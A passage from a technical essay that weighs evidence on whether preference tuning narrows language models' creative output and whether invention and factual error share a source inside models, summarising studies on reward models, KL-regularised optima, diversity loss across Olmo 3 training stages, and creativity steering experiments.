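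Their proposed improvement, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. The method therefore detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each judgment used.

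The researchers also made the reward model more cautious by scoring each answer at the low end (the first percentile) of its range. With the ten-level version, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

The same caution would probably backfire for the request about Rome. The accurate and imaginative answers would each have a wide range of scores, because each pleases one group and disappoints the other, while the mixed answer would have a narrow range. Judging each answer by the low end of its range would therefore put the mixed answer further ahead. Distributional preference learning could help developers find requests where purposes conflict, but it can't identify which purpose a particular user has.

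### When the request reveals the purpose

The main objection to applying the theorem to facts and fiction is that most requests make their purpose clear. Someone who asks for a short story about a bear, for example, wants fiction. In such cases the purpose isn't hidden, so Bradley-Terry training can give each request its own ranking.

A detail of the HH-RLHF experiment supports the objection. Siththaranjan and colleagues first used the original labels, and the combined reward models handled both criteria. Most requests in the helpfulness half were harmless questions, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the models could identify the kind of request and apply the matching criterion. To create the conflict behind the 25.1% figure, the researchers had to make the criterion impossible to infer, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the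 data by the opposite criterion.

A reward model can probably distinguish a request for a story from a request for a date at least as easily. If so, the Borda result applies mainly to requests like the one about Rome, and neither the theorem nor the experiment shows how common those are.

### When purpose and request come apart

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that inferring the purpose from the type of request is itself risky. Developers often collect judgments from the same people who wrote the requests, so a person's purpose influences both what they ask and how they judge the answers, which statisticians call confounding. If people who care about harmlessness only write hostile requests, the data contain no examples of what harmlessness means for ordinary requests.

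To measure the effect, the researchers used the relabelled version of HH-RLHF and varied how often the judge's criterion matched the type of request. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and this time the reward models received the criterion as an input or had a separate output for each criterion. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three designs they tried. Random guessing would score 50%.

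| Training comparisons in which criterion and request matched | Accuracy on matching test cases | Accuracy on mismatched test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9–66.3% | 60.0–63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2–68.4% | 55.9–58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1–68.4% | 53.5–54.9% |

When the criterion matched the request in every training example, the models did well on matching cases but little better than chance on mismatched ones, even when given the criterion. When 90% of training examples matched, the most successful design was one that penalized internal representations from which the criterion could be predicted. It scored 58.9% on mismatched cases, but when all training examples matched, it did no better than the other designs.

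The absolute figures should be treated with some caution. The reward models were small networks on top of fixed representations from Llama 3 8B, and larger ones might generalize better. The labels for mismatched cases came from GPT-3.5. When it applied the same criterion as the human judges, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. Noisy labels limit the accuracy any model can reach on those cases, but they don't explain why accuracy fell as mismatched examples were removed from training.

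A request for fiction can also have a partly factual purpose, as when a teacher asks for a story that shows a class how the Romans elected their consuls. If every story request in the training data came from a user who wanted free invention, no comparison would have penalized a story for making up an election rule. The reward model might then reward a made-up rule in the teacher's story, even if its input included the teacher's purpose.

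A reward model can also fail to separate two qualities when everyone has the same purpose. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar constructed judgments in which following the instruction counted for three quarters and truthfulness for one quarter. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training, then tested the reward model on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instruction better. It chose correctly in 64.5% of these pairs when the training correlation was zero, but in only 57.8% when it was 0.9. On pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. The natural correlation in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the experiment, is 0.63. The two qualities separate in fiction, where following the instruction means writing sentences that aren't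 true.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how developers collect judgments. Assigning requests to judges at random would break the link between purpose and type of request, and asking judges for their reasons would expose some of the hidden context. If that is right, premise 2 describes a weakness of common preference data more than a limit on what preference tuning can learn. The premise is convincing for requests like the one about Rome and the teacher's story, but much less so for the capital of Australia and the bear at the beach, where the request itself shows which standard applies.

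## How preference tuning narrows what a model writes

Even if a reward model judges every bear story well, the assistant might still tell the same one twenty times, because scores only rank the answers. How often the assistant gives each answer depends on how training turns scores into probabilities. Premise 3 is that this step narrows the output for every kind of request. Developers include the KL penalty partly to prevent such narrowing, so it helps to work out which probabilities maximize the penalized objective.

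### The solution of the objective

For a single request, the objective is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the maximum, define a new set of probabilities

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

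$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every possible assistant. The distance in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Ideal training therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this solution that the trained model cannot collapse onto a single answer, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This rules out only the most extreme collapse, since a user who asks twenty times almost certainly won't see a story with a probability of one in a billion.

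GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look instead at how probable two answers are relative to each other. $Z$ then cancels, and

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two bear stories, and one scores 0.3 higher than the other. With $\beta$ at 1, the higher-scoring story becomes $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it becomes $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely.

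Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 means 57% of judges prefer the first story. At $\beta = 1$, the assistant would write the two stories in the same proportion, 57 to 43. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would write the first one 95% of the time, even though 43% of judges prefer the second. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a $\beta$ of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a gap of only 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. They argue that successful training produces this narrowing even with perfect data and unlimited computing power.

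Applying the same arithmetic to a factual question gives some support to the argument against a single assistant. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer "Canberra" and "Sydney", and 95% of judges choose "Canberra", a gap of 3. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 20 to 1, so the assistant still answers "Sydney" nearly 5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about ten trillion to one. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore removes the factual error but also nearly removes one of the two stories. The conflict eases if judges are close to unanimous about the facts. At 99.9% agreement the gap is 6.9, and even at $\beta = 1$ the error falls to one answer in a thousand.

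### Equally good answers

If two answers have the same score, the second term of the formula is zero and their relative probability stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose the reference model chooses between two equally good plots in the ratio 60 to 40. The optimum keeps that ratio whatever the value of $\beta$. A good plot that the reference model rarely uses therefore stays rare compared with equally good common ones, and weakening the penalty doesn't change this.

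When a rare answer is also better, $\beta$ determines whether the tuned model favours it. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model favours an answer scoring 0.75 by nearly 7 to 1 over an answer scoring 1. After tuning, the two are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.13, and the better answer is more likely only below that value.

In practice, training can narrow the output further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of values of $\beta$, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the ordinary training runs. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximizing average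 reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. A model that always answers 1 gets the same average reward as one that alternates, so if training drifts towards one number, the reward doesn't correct the drift.

Finished assistants behave similarly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some requests, the odds in favour of one option were over a million to one, a gap of more than 14 on the logarithmic scale the model uses internally. A temperature of 2 would halve that gap, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

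### Judges' liking for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges give equally good answers different scores, contrary to what the equal-score case assumes, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. The paper calls this preference typicality bias and connects it to older findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things just from encountering them often.

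They model the bias by adding a term to the score:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. A base model's probability for a text serves as the measure of how typical the text is. Putting this score into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

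The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, so two equally good plots that started at 60 to 40 end at $60^2$ to $40^2$, or 69 to 31. A power of 5 would make it 88 to 12. The effect is strongest when many answers are about equally good, as with stories and jokes, because familiarity then determines which is favored. When one answer is much better than the rest, as with the capital of Australia, the difference in quality can outweigh the bias.

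To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

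This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't give the size of the power in the formula. The measurements used probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer hundreds of tokens long, the same bias would imply a much smaller $\alpha$. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A more typical answer may be clearer or better organized, and judges who prefer it for that reason aren't biased.

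AI judges and reward models may add to the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models' scores correlate with how typical a text is of particular model families. It suggests that reward models may reward a recognizable style instead of quality. A narrowed model that judged other models' writing could in principle narrow them further. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges.

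### A correction to the objective

Since the optimum depends on the scores, a developer can change the scores to get a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, $z$. Answers below the threshold keep their scores, and each answer $y$ above it gets a new one:

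$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The rarer a good answer is in the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the 60 to 40 example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the common plot is the anchor and the rare one gains $0.1 \times \ln 1.5$, or about 0.04. At the optimum, this multiplies the rare plot's share by 1.5 relative to the anchor's, making the two equally likely. Because the new scores replace the old ones, small differences in the judges' opinions of good answers and their liking for familiar text now affect only which answers pass the threshold.

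In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two almost equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests against a reward model, then counted the functionally distinct answers it gave to a set of creative test questions. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 after two versions of MARA, with an uncertainty of about 0.25 on each figure. MARA's answers also scored higher with a second reward model that was not used in training.

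The chat experiment is a weak test of the correction, because the standard methods had removed hardly any distinct answers. MARA did no better than the standard methods on the average difference in meaning between answers, and all of them scored below the starting model. The theory also doesn't fully match what users want, because MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, not of plots. If one plot has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, equal probability for every text would still make the first plot a hundred times as common. Other methods, such as the one in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), directly reward variety within a group of answers.

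### Losses at each stage of training

The formula describes an optimum that real training may never reach, and preference tuning is only one of several stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of what each stage does. It studies 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have released its weights after every stage, along with the training data. The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model.

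The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. It first imitates about 2.3 million example answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then goes through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model that has been trained only on the example answers, then learns from about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. It then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without example answers or preference pairs.

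Karouzos and colleagues gave these models requests from 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, contested questions and stories. They sampled 16 answers to each request and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

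| Line | Example answers | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines end with about the same variety but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The Think line imitates two related teacher models that write a narrow range of answers, so it has little variety left by the time it reaches DPO. The Instruct line learns from more sources and reaches DPO with more variety, which DPO then cuts sharply.

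For stories, the researchers also reported an effective number of modes, which would be 1 if all 16 stories had the same meaning and 16 if they were unrelated. The base model scored 6.9, and both full lines ended at about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of paired comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons, so its training had not improved the fiction.

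The judge compared individual stories, so it would not have penalized a model for repeating itself from one story to the next. But base models often stray from the request, so some of those 6.9 modes may be stories that nobody would want. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1, but the researchers used 0.6 for every model, so the base model's stories could vary more in normal use.

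The narrowing is easy to miss because it affects meaning more than wording. On the story task, the Think line's score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final one, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user would see different wording but much the same story. Making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning didn't restore the variety, apart from small increases on stories and on a test of instruction-following, and it lowered accuracy on six tasks by 8% to 32%. The researchers conclude that the loss is in the model's weights, not in the format of its answers.

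Other studies agree that post-training narrows the output but disagree about which stages do so. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared poems from successive training stages of a Tülu 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4% on their measure of variety in meaning, and the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after DPO. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, lost variety at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. If Karouzos and colleagues are right about the data, we should expect such disagreements, because each model learned from different examples.

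### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, since wrong answers differ from the right one and usually from each other. To separate this harmless loss of variety from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on the six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. The loss that remains among the correct answers is real narrowing.

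The share of lost variety that was real narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions. It was 57–64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, it was less than 10%, so nearly all the lost variety there had come from errors.

Even real narrowing can matter little next to the gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved a problem correctly in about 8.5 of 16 attempts, and its correct solutions had 1.7 effective modes. The final Think model was right in about 15 of 16, and the tuned models' correct solutions had between 1.3 and 1.6 effective modes. A pupil who wants the answer benefits greatly from this change. The narrowing hurts anyone who relies on independent attempts, for example by asking 16 times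 and taking the most common answer. Doing so raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4.

Narrowing can also make a factual assistant worse. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Every model was less accurate on these questions when it gave the most common of 16 answers than when it gave its single most likely answer. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception, so a user who checks by asking again is likely to get the same wrong answer.

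Researchers can't make the same split for stories, because no program can mark a story as correct. The 97% win rate shows that the typical story improved, but not how many of the lost plots were good.

### Fiction and poetry

Comparing tuned models with human writers avoids some of the problems with using a base model as the standard. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points and had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue it, using the versions saved after each stage of training. They compared the continuations with the human author's text.

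One of their measures is how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human authors dwell on something and then jump, whereas a flat story advances in equal steps. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's unevenness was 8% below the human level. After training on the example answers it was 15% below, and by the end of training it was about 22% below. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity also became less common, and neutral ones more common.

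The styles also converged. *The New Yorker*'s fiction differs clearly in style from the amateur stories, but over 90% of that difference disappeared in the fully trained model's continuations. Li and colleagues note that the comparison with the base model is not quite clean, because the base model saw only the start of the story while the later versions also received an instruction. Their design also can't show which data or rewards were responsible.

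When users give little direction, current models return to a narrow set of names, places and jobs, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces this habit to particular training stories. Olmo 3's post-training included 78,958 stories, and only about 3,053 of them, less than 4%, contained any of 11 unusual words typical of this pattern. Those stories had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote, so it was not simply copying the most common kind of story in its training data. The paper leaves open whether post-training favours these stories because their subject matter is safe.

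Narrowed models can still write poetry, but they repeat the same words, openings and rhymes. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 tuned models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems by humans. That collection has only 1,442 poems, so the comparison is rough.

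But each model rhymed thousands of different words, between 3,794 and 6,929 even by the strictest count. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they seldom use their large vocabularies. This matches the theory, in which rare answers become less probable without disappearing. It also gives some hope that variety can be recovered without retraining. The study tested only finished models, though, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from preference tuning.

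Some of the narrowing may persist even under training methods designed to preserve variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, found that under such methods stories still became less varied in how they open and how their emotions rise and fall. The paper notes that researchers usually judge these methods by wording and embeddings, which can miss a shared emotional arc.

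### Similarity between different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that using different companies' assistants would add less variety to thirty pupils' stories than one might hope. They collected about 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them.

Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 leading models and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. The average between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, all 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different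 countries, used several of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models have written.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the similarity figures have no proper baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so their embeddings will be close even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so an effect remains after the correction, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw figures. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

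They also repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, appeared less often. They conclude that the answers do not form the two clusters that the original paper reported, and the current version of that paper describes only two prominent regions in a plot. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Still, the correction matters little to a user who wants an original metaphor, because about four answers in five mention a river.

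It is hard to explain why different models write alike by pointing to any one company's preference data. Typicality bias could be part of the reason, since judges everywhere may favour the same familiar text and base models learn from much the same web pages. Direct imitation could also contribute. For example, Karouzos and colleagues' Instruct line learned from answers written by GPT models.

### Evidence that preferences are not the main cause

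*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early challenge to the claim that preference training narrows models. Earlier reports of narrowing had concerned OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning, though people had assumed it was trained with RLHF. Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found no such preference for 97. On some requests, the model was less certain about the next word than the base model was. Conjecture argued that these results made sense because the KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point.

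That argument depends on the penalty being strong, and GX-Chen and colleagues' formula shows that a weak penalty gives little protection. Conjecture later added a caveat to the post because OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities more concentrated and less well calibrated. A commenter pointed out that uncertainty about the next word is the wrong thing to measure, since a model may have many ways to continue each sentence and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. The later finding that phrasing can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied supports the commenter's objection.

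Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) present a more recent challenge in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same request match, then divide the model's chance by that of the people or process it should imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its target, a higher ratio means it is too repetitive, and a lower ratio means it is too varied. For example, two rolls of a fair six-sided die match 1/6 of the time. If a model asked to roll a die always answers 4, its answers always match, so its ratio is 6.

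The researchers fine-tuned four small models that had already been through post-training on real people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. For solutions to programming problems, the researchers counted similar programs as well as identical ones. The starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

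They also prove that this must happen if the imitation is good enough. The model's chance of repeating itself can differ from the human chance by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for instance, allows a difference of at most 0.1. Training on example answers therefore moves the model's variety towards that of the examples, and narrows it only if the examples are less varied than the model's own answers.

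Skobelev and colleagues' result doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause of narrowing, because it concerns a model that imitates a sample of human answers, while preference tuning favours the answers that win comparisons. They acknowledge that the narrowing built into the preference objective would remain however many judgments a developer collected. But their result does show that narrowing is reversible. The Instruct line of Olmo 3 is another example. It started from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when it learned from more sources.

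### What preferences, data and quality each contribute

In Karouzos and colleagues' Instruct line, training on preference pairs accounts for 23 of the 66 points of variety lost, or about a third. In the Tülu poems it accounts for 10 of the 34.6 points lost, a little under a third, but those 10 points were half of the variety that remained after training on example answers. In the Think line it accounts for almost none of the loss. Most of the measured loss in these models comes from imitating example answers, which fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that a model takes on the variety of what it imitates.

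These shares probably understate the influence of preferences. Many of the example answers came from models such as GPT-4 that had already been preference-tuned, and a model trained to imitate a narrowed model becomes narrow too. Preferences can also affect which examples are chosen, as when OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers. None of these studies separates the effect of inherited preferences from that of other features of the data. An experiment could separate them by training copies of one base model on answers from human writers, base models and preference-tuned models, with everything else the same.

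Preference tuning improves quality most clearly in code and school mathematics, where much of the lost variety was wrong answers. Stories also improve, but by an unknown amount, because the tuned model was compared with a base model that makes a poor assistant. A fairer test would compare sets of stories rather than single ones and let readers penalize repetition.

As for premise 3, narrowing is common and sometimes severe, but it is neither universal nor uniform. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, and DPO slightly increased the Think line's variety on three mathematics and code tasks. Tuned models can also remain varied where they should not, as GPT-4o did on hard factual questions while repeating itself on creative requests. The formula for the optimum suggests a reason. If a reward model can't identify the right answer to an obscure question, it gives the competing guesses similar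 scores, and training leaves them about as varied as they were. But among good stories, a slight preference for the familiar is enough to make a few plots dominate. On this account, preference tuning narrows creative work, but the narrowing does not reliably improve accuracy.

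## Whether invention and factual error come from the same source in a model

Premise 4 is that whatever produces invention inside a model also produces factual error. If so, making the model's stories varied again would make it less accurate. Comparing different models can't show whether the premise is true, because a model that writes livelier stories and makes more mistakes than another may also differ from it in many other ways. A better test is to change something inside one model and measure the effect on both its storytelling and its accuracy.

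### Switching off parts of a model

Glazer and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open assistants with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Such models are stacks of layers, each with attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a larger block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to predict the next word. Researchers can therefore remove one component's contribution while the rest keep working.

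The researchers replaced a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, so that it no longer responded to the text at hand. They did this for every attention head and for every quarter of an MLP block, one at a time. (Removing a whole block damaged the model's text too much.)

After each removal, the model wrote stories for two benchmarks. In one, the model is given three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and told to write a story of up to five sentences that avoids the obvious plot. The surprise score for this benchmark measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. In the other, CS4, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. The researchers ranked the components by how much each removal lowered each score, averaged the two ranks, and kept the top ten components for each model.

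They then switched off these components one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer. For comparison, they did the same with 200 randomly chosen components. Switching off several of the ten creative components raised accuracy far more than switching off the random ones did. The removals barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, so general damage doesn't explain the lower creativity scores.

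This is the best evidence for premise 4, because it comes from an intervention on a single model. But the paper reports accuracy gains only for the components that beat the random control, so the average effect across all ten components is unclear.

Some of the gains may also reflect the format of the answers. The paper lists examples of answers that changed from wrong to right. With one component off, Qwen correctly named Germany as the host of the 2006 World Cup instead of Italy, the winner. But when Qwen was asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, the removal changed its answer from "1645", which is the right year, to "1640s". Another listed example changed "clothing" to "skirt" in a question about hobble, pencil and dirndl. Glazer and colleagues checked that the answers had not become shorter, but they did not separate factual corrections from answers that merely fitted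 the question better.

### Steering along a creative direction

The second experiment changed the model's internal state directly. For 50 sets of three words, each model wrote one story from the benchmark's prompt, which asks for an unconventional use of the words, and another from a prompt for a straightforward story. Glazer and colleagues averaged the internal state at one layer over all the words of each story. The creativity direction is the difference between the two averages:

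$$v = \bar h_{\text{creative}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}.$$

They added $\alpha v$ to the model's state at each new word it generated. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the state it was in when writing unconventional stories, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away. The table gives the results at the two extremes of $\alpha$ and without steering.

| Model and steering | TriviaQA accuracy | Surprise score of stories |
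|---|---|---|
| More accurate model, $\alpha = -2$ | 54.2% | 0.039 |
| More accurate model, no steering | 50.2% | 0.051 |
| More accurate model, $\alpha = +2$ | 44.0% | 0.057 |
| Less accurate model, $\alpha = -2$ | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| Less accurate model, no steering | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Less accurate model, $\alpha = +2$ | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The fall in accuracy at $\alpha = +2$ is weak evidence on its own, because pushing a model's state far enough in almost any direction will probably cause mistakes. The gain in accuracy at $\alpha = -2$ is harder to explain that way. In the less accurate model, steering towards creativity also eliminated a quarter of the correct answers but raised surprise by only 5%.

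Steering towards creativity had mixed effects on a different task, thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Llama's score rose from 19.3 to 28.6, while Qwen's rose only from 10.1 to 10.5.

The researchers also used 500 trivia questions to build a hallucination direction, which is the difference between the model's average state when it answered wrongly and its average state when it answered correctly. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

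These cosines are high for directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions still differ. The square of the cosine gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, which is 55% in Qwen and 48% in Llama. About half of the creativity direction is therefore at right angles to the hallucination direction. Steering along only that half might make stories more surprising with less loss of accuracy, but the paper does not test this.

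As a control, Glazer and colleagues used a supposedly unrelated direction, one that separates positive from negative film reviews. Its similarity to the other two directions was close to zero in Llama (−0.07 and −0.13), but in Qwen it overlapped moderately with both (−0.46 and −0.39).

It is also unclear what the shared part represents. The unconventional prompt rules out the obvious plot, so the model has to use less expected words. Wrong answers to trivia questions are probably more common when the model gives no single answer a high probability. Both directions might reflect how far the model is from a confident, predictable continuation. That would still produce a trade-off, but its cause would be more ordinary than a common mechanism for inventing things.

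### Whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

If invention and error always had the same source, every method of reducing hallucination should make a model less creative. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected roughly this but found otherwise when they tested three established methods on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

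In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. Decoding by contrasting layers compares next-word predictions from an earlier and a later layer, and favours words whose probability rose between the two. Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers measured divergent creativity, the psychologists' term for producing different and unusual ideas. For 199 programming problems, they calculated the share of techniques in the model's program that did not appear in a set of about 30 human solutions. For CS4 stories, they measured the variety of short word sequences. The table shows the approximate change relative to the same model without the method.

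| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Contrasting layers | −2.5% to −0.5%, apart from one result of +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Chain of verification produced its largest gain in the smallest model, Llama 1B, and the negative values all came from Mistral 7B. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to alternatives it would otherwise miss. Convergent creativity, which requires a program to work and obey the constraints, hardly changed under any method.

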